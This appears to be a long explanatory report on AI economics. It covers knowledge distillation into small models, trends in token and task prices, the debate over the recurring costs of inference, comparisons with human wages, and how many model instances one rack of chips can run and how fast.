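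In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. They also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one, which kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging all ten and took about a tenth of the computation to run.

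A language model makes the same kind of choice for each token, with its whole vocabulary as the possible answers. After "The doctor prescribed", a document in the training data might continue with "aspirin", whereas a teacher gives some probability to every plausible drug. The student can learn from all these probabilities at once.

### Learning from written answers and from graded attempts

Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer who has only the teacher's text can train the student to reproduce that text instead. The student then sees only the token the teacher chose at each step and loses the information in the probabilities. But if the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from the steps as well as the answer.

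The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in January 2025. Its reasoning model R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the attempts that succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company then trained six existing open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples, going through them only two or three times. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined two of these models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and confirms that DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning.

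A student trained only on text its teacher wrote gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This is a bigger problem on longer tasks. If a student goes wrong on 1% of its steps, it has about a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps, and after that it may be in a situation its training examples never covered.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student make the attempts and the teacher grade them. Suppose a student working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78", and adds these to get 418. At each token of the attempt, the teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. It gives a low probability to the 7 in "78", since 17 × 4 is 68, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at that point. Reinforcement learning based only on the final answer would mark 418 as wrong without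 locating the mistake. Grading an attempt also costs less than having the teacher write one, because the teacher can process a finished attempt all at once, as it would a prompt.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B combines the two approaches. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, it learned to reason from a teacher with 235 billion parameters, by training both on the teacher's text and on the teacher's grading of Qwen3-8B's own attempts. It skipped the reinforcement learning stages its teacher went through. The teacher uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-8B has about a third that many in total, so it needs about a third of the arithmetic per token.

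### When distillation beats other training

DeepSeek also tried training small models directly with reinforcement learning, but reports that its distilled models did better (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only favour successful attempts if there are some. If a small model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has less than a 2% chance of containing a success, and without one the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A teacher's solution gives the student a complete example every time. However, DeepSeek was reporting on its own models, and its comparison includes the cost of training the students but not the cost of training R1.

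*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training on text, once the computation used to train the teacher is counted. The researchers, mainly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted new text. Given enough data or computation, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's training budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or would have other uses.

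A rough calculation shows why the second condition matters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 2 for inference. Training a student with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a teacher with 30 billion parameters supplies probabilities for those tokens, that adds 3 × 10²² FLOP, over three times the compute used to train the student. Training the teacher on 600 billion tokens would take another 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The whole project would take about sixteen times as much compute as training the student alone, and a developer could instead use that compute to train the student on sixteen times as much text. If the teacher is already running as a commercial product, the developer doesn't need to train it for this project. If the developer also stores the probabilities and uses them for ten students, the compute used to produce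 them is divided among all ten.

Busbridge and colleagues found that in distillation, a stronger teacher model produces a better student only up to a point. Beyond that, the student gets worse because the teacher is too hard for it to imitate. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected how well the teacher predicted text. A developer with a very strong model may therefore get a better small student by using a weaker teacher, although the experiments covered text prediction and not the kind of reasoning distilled from R1.

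Earlier evidence on distilled models was mixed. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones they had been distilled or pruned from (pruning removes parts of the network). Only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had a higher capability density than its original. They suggest that the others had too little training after compression. But density is a strict test, because a student with a lower density than its teacher may still be better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. That second comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing how to train a small model. The study also dates from 2024, before developers began distilling long reasoning.

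These results don't isolate distillation's share of the yearly price fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that greater use of distillation and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may help explain why prices fall faster at high levels of performance than at low ones, but they didn't test either explanation. In their data, distillation could account for at most the threefold algorithmic gain, and its real contribution must be smaller because longer training and better serving software account for some of that gain.

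### What a student loses

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate a stronger one copied its style more than its ability. That criticism applies less clearly to later students trained on the output of reasoning models such as R1. R1's training focused on tasks with checkable answers, and a student can't get a mathematics problem right by sounding confident. The later students probably did better partly because they copied long worked solutions, which contain much more of the method than short, polished replies do. This doesn't mean that a student acquires all of its teacher's knowledge.

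Small models have less room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, from facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. For example, a model must either store or look up the year in which an obscure university contest began. Experiments that Li cites put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a student with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 2 gigabytes of facts, while a teacher the size of R1 can hold about 170 gigabytes.

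Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, and used them to test open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with size. If facts could be packed into fewer parameters as quickly as the densing law implies for skills, a model of a given size should have gained about 31 percentage points over two years. The estimated gain was about 3 points, and the data are consistent with no gain. The study is a preprint by a single author, and Li dropped any question that a stronger benchmark model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filter favours the conclusion that larger models know more and probably makes the link between size and knowledge look more consistent than it is, but it doesn't obviously explain why models of the same size improved so little over time.

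The missing facts matter less when a model can search for them. Storing more facts also doesn't have to make a model much more expensive to run. Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted factual knowledge better than active parameter count did. A developer can therefore store many facts in a large model and keep computation low by using only a small part of it for each token, though the model needs a machine with more memory.

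Students are also weaker outside the material they trained on. In their most extreme handwriting experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a student only on images of 7s and 8s. It got 47% of the test digits wrong, or 13% after they corrected its bias towards those two answers. It had learned a surprising amount about the other eight digits, but it still made far more errors than a student trained on all ten.

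The same problem may affect long tasks. DeepSeek trained R1's students on samples capped at 32,768 tokens. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5 typically used at least 100,000 tokens on an hour-long software task, so the students saw no complete example of work on that scale. They may still manage some of it, since long tasks consist partly of short ones, but scores on exam questions are weak evidence that they can.

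A teacher's safety training may not carry over to its student either. R1 had a further stage of reinforcement learning for safety, using 106,000 prompts labelled as safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of comparable training for the two students it examined. A student that matches its teacher at mathematics may therefore respond differently to a dangerous request.

### From frontier models to a single graphics card

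According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This holds on several measures, including GPQA, general-knowledge questions and users' votes comparing chatbots. Quantization helps these models fit in the card's memory. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which leaves some room for the KV cache on a 24-gigabyte card.

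Better graphics cards explain little of this. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the effective size of the largest model a chip of a given price can run doubles about every 88 days. Rising density alone would double it about every 100 days, so better hardware shortens the doubling time by only about 12 days. Both figures depend on the densing law, which tends to exaggerate progress, but most of the gain clearly comes from models getting smaller.

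The lag is probably longer for abilities that these tests measure poorly. A model small enough to run on a graphics card has little room for rare facts, and a model that scores well on short questions may not do well on tasks that take hours. Epoch AI expects the abilities that do fit in such a small model to be widely available, without restrictions, less than a year after they appear at the frontier. That would make it hard for a government to control a capability by regulating only the companies that develop it first.

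Distillation can only spread an ability that a teacher already has, so developers need another method to create new ones. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to create R1 before it could produce the 800,000 samples, and training the students was a comparatively small job. In some of the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the student predicted text slightly better than its teacher did, but that doesn't show that a student can solve a kind of problem its teacher never solves. If frontier models stopped improving, developers could still distill those models' existing abilities into smaller models and run more instances on the same chips, until the small models ran out of capacity.

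## Does a cheaper token mean a cheaper finished task?

Cheaper tokens make a task cheaper only if the model doesn't use enough extra tokens to cancel the saving. For work that models could already do, the saving has usually outweighed the extra tokens, which is why the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell 13-fold a year in Epoch AI's September 2026 study. For the hardest work that the newest models can do, the cost of a task has often risen. The buyer also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results.

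Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for a model that fixes a small software fault in 50,000 tokens. The fix costs 50 cents. A year later the price is $1 per million tokens, but the company has moved to a newer system that uses a million tokens on the same kind of fault, so the fix costs $1. The token price has fallen by 90%, but the fix costs twice as much because it uses twenty times as many tokens. The company may still be better off if the new system succeeds more often or can repair faults the old one could not.

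### Where the extra tokens come from

Reasoning models account for some of the increase, but agents can account for much more. An agent is a model that works in a loop, running a command or a search, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Quartz (2026) reports that, in a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. But an agent that fixes a bug in a large program is doing a bigger job than a chatbot that answers a question about ten lines of code.

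Most of the tokens an agent uses are text it has already read, because the model rereads the whole record of the job at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total. After 100 steps it has read about 10 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading.

Sellers charge less for this rereading because they can reuse the KV cache from the previous step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At low reasoning effort, reread text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. An average token in these runs cost about a fifteenth as much as an output token. The bill can therefore rise much less than a thousandfold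 when the number of tokens rises a thousandfold.

Failed attempts cost money too, so using less reasoning can make a finished task more expensive. On one coding task in the same paper, agents that received only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. A buyer who keeps retrying at low effort needs about two attempts per success, so low effort is cheaper only if each attempt costs less than about half as much as one at high effort. On most of the paper's other tasks, agents nearly always succeeded at any setting, and extra reasoning helped very little.

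### The rising cost of a record score

Many buyers also want the best model available, and its cost has risen while the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running a test on whichever model held the record for it. Across three tests of science, mathematics and software repair, that cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price per token generally fell. They attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning.

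The cost of reaching a given score can fall even as the cost of setting a new record rises. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold, but raising the record by one percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference, then setting the new record costs ten times as much as setting the old one did. Reaching the old score now costs a tenth of what it used to.

The 3- to 18-fold range is only a rough guide because it is based on few record-holding models, seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests. One unusually expensive model could change the rate a lot. The most extreme case the paper mentions comes from another test, the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, on which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting, a price few customers would have paid.

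Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress in scores depended on higher spending, using the larger group of models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. At the estimated rate of progress, a score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would have risen to about 79% after a year, or to about 66% if the cost per test had stayed constant. Spending mattered less on the mathematics and software tests. On the mathematics test, a model that cost 10 cents to run matched the score of a $1 model from about three months earlier.

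These tests hold the size of the job constant. A GPQA question is the same length and difficulty in 2025 as it was in 2024, so the rising cost of a record score reflects more spending per question. If a company's bills rise because it gives its agents bigger jobs, it may still be getting more work for each dollar.

### A price index for finished tasks

Record-setting models are a small part of the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure what happened to the price of a task across all of it. Zhu collected list prices for 3,208 models from 86 sellers, covering February 2024 to August 2026, and used scores from 64 tests to estimate a single capability number, θ, for each model that had enough scores. A regression then separates the effect of capability on price from the effect of time:

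**log(price) = α + β × θ + δₜ**

The coefficient δₜ measures how much the price of a given capability has changed by month t. To get a price per task, Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Zhu ran the regression on a few months of data at a time, moved the window forward a month, and joined the results, so that β, the premium buyers pay for a more capable model, could change with the market.

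The first version of the paper compared token and task prices over seven-month windows. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, while the price per task stopped falling and, on the central estimate, rose about 60% a year. The interval around the task estimate ran from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise, so Zhu claimed only that the two prices were moving at different rates, and the interval for that difference barely excluded zero. With thirteen-month windows, the price per task instead fell faster than the price per token. Zhu didn't treat this reversal as evidence, because it rested on five monthly changes and the study's own rule required twelve.

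Zhu has since withdrawn the result. The revised version gives three estimates of the yearly change in the price per task, converted here from logarithms into percentages:

| Method | Period | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
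| Thirteen-month windows | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero, and some central estimates are above zero while others are below it. The token counts are the main weakness. The firm that supplied them measured each model once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. If a developer had updated a model in 2025 to reason more briefly, the index would not reflect the saving.

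Zhu still claims in the revised paper that the capability-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. This is far slower than the 13-fold fall Epoch AI found, mostly because the two studies measure different things. Zhu averages over the models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach each score. Only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for some score in Epoch AI's study have a price per task in Zhu's data, so Zhu's index can't be used to test the faster figure. The index also doesn't support the claim that finished tasks have stopped getting cheaper, though readers of the first version may still repeat it.

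### Costs that recur with every use

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the growing use of inference changes the economics of AI progress. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use. If training costs $100 million and customers run a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. If they run two billion, it adds 5 cents. But if the model instead improves by doing an extra 50 cents' worth of reasoning on each task, customers pay 50 cents more per task, however many tasks they run.

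In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI divides Ord's argument into two claims. The first is that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so customers have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit. The second is that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, because it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

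Ord got the 10,000 figure from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, gaining 60 points would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

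Denain accepts much of the first claim. He agrees that the new abilities often come with longer outputs, and that a customer who wants them at launch may have to pay a lot. But he argues that the cost doesn't stay high, because smaller models catch up, chips and serving software improve, and developers train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

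His main example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Although each GPT-5.2 token cost more, the total cost still fell about threefold, compared with a nearly ninefold drop in tokens.

A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold range that Denain thought typical. One score and two models from one company can't establish a trend, but Epoch AI's later study makes this part of the reply much stronger. Denain also has doubts about how far the trend will go, because models may become too small to act as capable agents however well developers train them, and heavily distilled models seem to do better on tests than in other work.

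On the second claim, Denain notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, that the slopes come from only a few points, and that better training methods can change the slopes. In one study of reinforcement learning, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. A doubling would close the gap Ord saw in the o1 charts. But the study used far less computation than o1 did, so it mostly shows that the 10,000 figure is unreliable and doesn't establish a better one.

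Denain's reply shows that the high cost of any particular ability is temporary, but the cost of staying at the frontier could still keep rising. Suppose each year's hardest new task costs five times as much at launch as the previous year's, and every task gets ten times cheaper within a year. The new tasks cost $10, $50 and $250 at launch, so a buyer who always waits a year pays $1, $5 and $25. Waiting cuts the bill by 90%, but the bill still grows fivefold every year. Chip shortages could increase it further, since Epoch AI expects them to raise the price of frontier models in particular. Ord is therefore right about buyers who need the newest abilities at launch, and Denain is right about those who can wait for a given ability to become affordable.

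A company can also sometimes turn a recurring cost into a one-time cost. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that serves customers from inference used in training. If a developer runs a model at length to solve hard problems, then distils the solutions into a cheaper model, it pays for the long reasoning only once.

### Comparison with an engineer's wage

A rising bill matters less if the AI is doing work that would have cost much more to have a person do. Epoch AI's October 2025 figures for an hour-long software task are $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for an engineer, so the AI costs between a hundredth and a fifth as much. If the token count behind the GPT-5 figure covers only the text the model writes, the full cost is higher, because the text it rereads is also billed. In the Kimi K3 figures, the text the model read accounted for almost half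 the cost.

Longer tasks can cost much more per hour of human work they replace. Ord calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. For o3, he calculated $350 per hour on 90-minute tasks, well above an engineer's wage. These figures are for tasks near the limit of what each model could do at any budget, where a little more ability takes a lot more computation. He found moderate evidence that the hourly cost at this limit was rising exponentially.

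Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion about the trend. It compared models at their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The AI's cost at that length, as a share of the human cost, hadn't increased across successive frontier models. The horizon also kept doubling about every three months when Redwood capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what a person would cost.

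If an engineer costs $75 an hour, that cap is about $2.30 for a one-hour task. If task length doubles every three months, then after a year the same rule would allow about $37 for a sixteen-hour task that would cost $1,200 in wages. The AI bill is sixteen times larger, but it is the same fraction of the human cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. By that definition, a bill that grows in proportion to the job isn't inference scaling, and it doesn't bring AI any closer to costing more than people.

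The two findings can both be true. Ord measured costs near the limit of what each model can do, where they are high, while the cap confines Redwood's comparison to tasks that models do cheaply. The range of such tasks has been growing quickly. These tasks are more relevant to most buyers, because nobody has to use an agent where an engineer would cost less. Ord's costs matter more to someone forecasting when AI will first do a very long task at all.

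For tasks that GPT-5 could already do, the comparison should also have moved further in AI's favour. A 13-fold fall would take the $1 to $10 of October 2025 to between 8 and 77 cents a year later. This estimate is extrapolated from test scores, and nobody has measured the fall on the software tasks themselves.

None of these comparisons includes the time people spend checking the work. Suppose an AI attempt costs $5, a person checks the result, and an engineer at $75 an hour does the one-hour task from scratch whenever the AI has failed. The expected cost is:

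**cost per finished task = AI attempt + checking + (1 − success rate) × human cost**

| Case | AI attempt | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% success, 10-minute check | $5.00 | $12.50 | $7.50 | $25.00 |
| 50% success, 10-minute check | $5.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 | $55.00 |
| 50% success, 30-minute check | $5.00 | $37.50 | $37.50 | $80.00 |
| 50% success, 10-minute check, AI ten times cheaper | $0.50 | $12.50 | $37.50 | $50.50 |

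If the check takes half an hour and the AI succeeds 50% of the time, the company would do better to give the job straight to the engineer. Making the AI ten times cheaper saves only $4.50, while raising its success rate from 50% to 90% saves $30. The calculation also favors the AI, because it leaves out the cost of failures that the check misses and of any damage done by failed attempts.

Cheaper tokens are worth much more when a computer can check the work. If an automatic test reliably identifies a correct repair, the company can run the agent until a repair passes. If each attempt costs $5 and half succeed, a finished repair costs $10 on average. If the cost of an attempt falls to 50 cents, the average falls to $1. The company can then also afford to use agents that fail often. Even an agent that succeeds one time in twenty would repair a fault for $10 on average, as long as its failures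 are independent and it can solve the problem at all.

Much ordinary work has no such test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial, reported in November 2026, of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. For such work, an employer still has to pay someone to find and correct the mistakes, and at current token prices that person's time will often cost more than the AI.

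## How many copies can one machine run, and how fast can each copy go?

One rack of recent Nvidia chips can run roughly 11,000 instances of a large open model at once on short texts, with each instance writing about four times as fast as a person thinks in words. The number drops to the hundreds when each instance has to keep a long document or a large program in memory. An operator can also run fewer instances to make each one faster, but every token then costs more.

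### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

To run a model, a chip fetches weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the speed. Which one is slower depends on whether the model is processing input or generating output.

During prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is already available. It fetches each weight once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. During decoding, the model needs each token before it can start on the next, so the chip uses each weight it fetches on only one token per instance and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

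In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through an example using Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The example uses a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together can do 720 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 576 terabytes a second from memory. The rack could do the roughly 64 billion operations for one token in 0.09 microseconds, but reading the 16 gigabytes of active weights takes 28 microseconds, about 300 times as long. A rack serving a single instance would therefore leave its arithmetic units idle nearly all the time.

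Batching keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy by using each reading of the weights for many instances. Continuous batching, which SemiAnalysis lists among the standard techniques, lets a new request join as soon as another finishes, so the batch stays full even though some answers are much longer than others.

### A rack serving Kimi K2.6

Suppose each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, which is slightly longer than the average request in the usage data Epoch AI consulted. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. Any one token needs only a small part of them, but in a batch of more than about 100 instances, nearly every weight is active for at least one. The rack therefore has to read all 500 gigabytes at every step:

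**500 GB ÷ 576 TB per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds**

Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps, or about 868 milliseconds of weight reading, no matter how many instances are running. Prefill adds one more pass through the weights, for a total of about 869 milliseconds.

The remaining work grows with the number of instances. Each one has a KV cache of about 0.28 gigabytes, and reading it 1,000 times takes about 0.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for each prompt and 0.5 for each answer. For a batch of B instances:

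**memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

**arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds**

The rack can overlap prompt processing with decoding by splitting new prompts into slices and processing them while the decoding steps wait on memory. This is called chunked prefill. The batch then takes as long as the longer of the two.

With 100 instances, memory takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic only 150, so the rack writes 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, or about 109,000 a second. With 870 instances, memory and arithmetic both take about 1.3 seconds, and throughput reaches roughly 667,000 tokens a second. At that point the arithmetic units are fully used. With 1,740 instances the rack still produces 667,000 tokens a second, so each instance runs at half the speed it would with 870.

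Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, and each step took another 5 milliseconds for communication and scheduling. The low memory figure includes time the chips spend passing data to one another. After these losses, and with the help of a technique called speculative decoding, the rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second.

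Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users will find acceptable. Dividing 400,000 by 35 gives about 11,000 instances. (The division is simple arithmetic and not a figure that Epoch AI published.)

The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the fastest benchmark runs used much smaller machines than a full rack. Before calibration, Epoch AI's model overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the best closed models, and the same rack would run fewer instances of a larger model. Epoch AI guesses from pricing that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model of April 2026.

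The number of instances also depends on how slowly each one is allowed to run. The weights leave about 12.9 terabytes of the rack's memory free, enough for about 40,000 caches of this size. An operator whose users don't need fast responses could therefore run 40,000 instances at about 10 tokens a second each. Total output would barely change, because 11,000 instances already keep the arithmetic units almost fully busy.

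### Why long contexts cut the number

A KV cache grows in proportion to the text it records. At 128,000 tokens, which a long coding session can easily exceed, each Kimi K2.6 instance needs about 4.5 gigabytes instead of 0.28. The rack's memory then holds at most 2,900 instances.

Memory traffic sets a tighter limit. At 35 tokens a second, each step can take at most 28.6 milliseconds. On Epoch AI's calibrated values, the fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 2.9, which leaves 20.7 for reading caches. In that time the rack can read about 3.6 terabytes, enough for roughly 13,000 short caches or 800 long ones. These figures cover only the writing, without speculative decoding. Adding memory doesn't raise this limit much. Nvidia's newer GB300 rack has 50% more memory but reads it no faster.

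Long prompts also take disproportionately more arithmetic to read, because the model relates each token to all the tokens before it. Doubling the prompt quadruples that part of the work. At 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI's idealised rack runs out of spare arithmetic at 130 instances instead of about 870. When the prompt grows from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, Epoch AI's estimate of the potential output of all such racks falls fortyfold. The same drop would leave one rack producing about 10,000 tokens a second, enough for fewer than 300 instances at 35 tokens a second each.

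That number is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI assumes that every request arrives with a new prompt, which the rack has to process from the beginning. An agent can reuse the KV cache from its previous step, and prices reflect the saving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for input reused from a cache, a fortieth as much. For an agent that keeps its cache, 800 instances is a better estimate than 300.

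Developers and operators can reduce the burden of caches in several ways. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of each token's entry, which roughly triples the arithmetic for that part of the model but greatly reduces memory traffic. Some other models use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a growing record. Operators can also move a cache to a server's ordinary memory while its agent waits for a program to finish, then bring it back. The waiting agent takes up almost no room on the chips, so a rack can have many more agents in progress than it is running at any moment.

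### What it costs to make each copy faster

With fewer instances in the batch, each step involves less arithmetic and fewer caches, so every instance gets its next token sooner. But the rack costs the same to run, so each token costs more. The table shows results calculated from Epoch AI's formulas and calibrated values for five batch sizes, again with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The calculations leave out speculative decoding.

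| Instances | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 | 1× |
| 5,000 | 60 | 302,000 | 1.2× |
| 2,000 | 89 | 178,000 | 2× |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 | 3.4× |
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 | 29× |

Raising each copy's speed from 36 to 60 tokens a second adds about a fifth to the cost of a token, but raising it from 105 to 124 makes a token more than eight times as expensive. The cost rises almost vertically near 127 tokens a second, because each step takes at least 7.9 milliseconds: 2.9 to read the weights and 5 of fixed delay. Very small batches can go somewhat faster, since they don't need to read all the weights.

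The table also shows that real losses raise the best batch size. In the idealised rack, throughput stops rising at 870 instances. With the calibrated values, it is still rising at 5,000, because a larger batch also spreads the 5-millisecond delay over more instances.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, raises the speed limit. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decoding speed for a given batch. On the calibrated rack, three tokens every 7.9 milliseconds would be about 380 a second. Total throughput rises less, by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because drafting doesn't speed up prefill. It also doesn't help once arithmetic is the bottleneck, since checking several tokens takes more arithmetic than writing one.

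An operator needs different hardware to go much faster. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with memory next to the arithmetic units, so weights travel only a short distance. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines, up to 14 times the standard speed. The GB200 rack couldn't match that with Kimi K2.6 even if reading the weights took no time, because three tokens per 5-millisecond delay is only 600 a second. Smaller models go faster still. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports over 1,000 tokens a second for that model, which OpenAI built for coding.

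These maximum speeds are the companies' own figures. In its August announcement, OpenAI gave no price for Ultrafast and offered it only to selected customers, with wider access to follow as capacity grew. By November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also listed the mode for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026.

### What buyers pay for speed

At standard prices, leading models in late 2026 generate about 50 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measured 54 for GPT-6 Astra, while Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many models, showed 47 on its *GPT-6 Astra* page. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. These speeds vary with the load on the provider's machines.

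Sellers also offer faster modes of the same models:

| Faster mode | Gain in speed | Output price per million tokens | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5× (advertised) | $25 → $150 | 6× |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 2.5× (advertised) | $40 → $80 | 2× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8× (47 → 84 per second) | $50 → $100 | 2× |

The Opus 4.6 prices are what Anthropic charged when it introduced the mode earlier in 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Within the year, the price for the same advertised speedup fell from six times the standard price to twice. The Astra speeds come from live traffic on Vercel, whose *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page lists the higher price. They are a useful check on the advertised speeds, which are maximums.

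Doubling the price for 2.5 times the speed almost exactly matches the cost increase in the Kimi K2.6 table when speed rises from 36 to 89 tokens a second. The match is partly luck, since these are different models and a price includes a margin, but it suggests that doubling the price could cover the cost of running smaller batches. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the mode as the same model configured to prioritize speed over cost, with no change in quality.

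Buyers can also accept slower answers in exchange for a lower price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists half-price modes for customers who don't need an immediate answer, which lets the company run their work when its machines have spare capacity.

Changing speed partway through a job can be expensive. Anthropic keeps separate caches for its fast and standard modes, so a customer who switches to fast mode pays for the whole conversation again as new input. With 500,000 tokens of context on Fable 5.2, that costs $8, compared with 10 cents to reread the same text from the standard cache. Anthropic advises customers to turn fast mode on at the start, and to use standard speed for long jobs that nobody is watching.

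### Tokens per second and the speed of thought

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second at three-quarters of a word per token. By this measure, an instance generating 35 tokens a second thinks four times as fast as a person. GPT-6 Astra, at 54 tokens a second, thinks more than six times as fast, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines nearly 90 times as fast.

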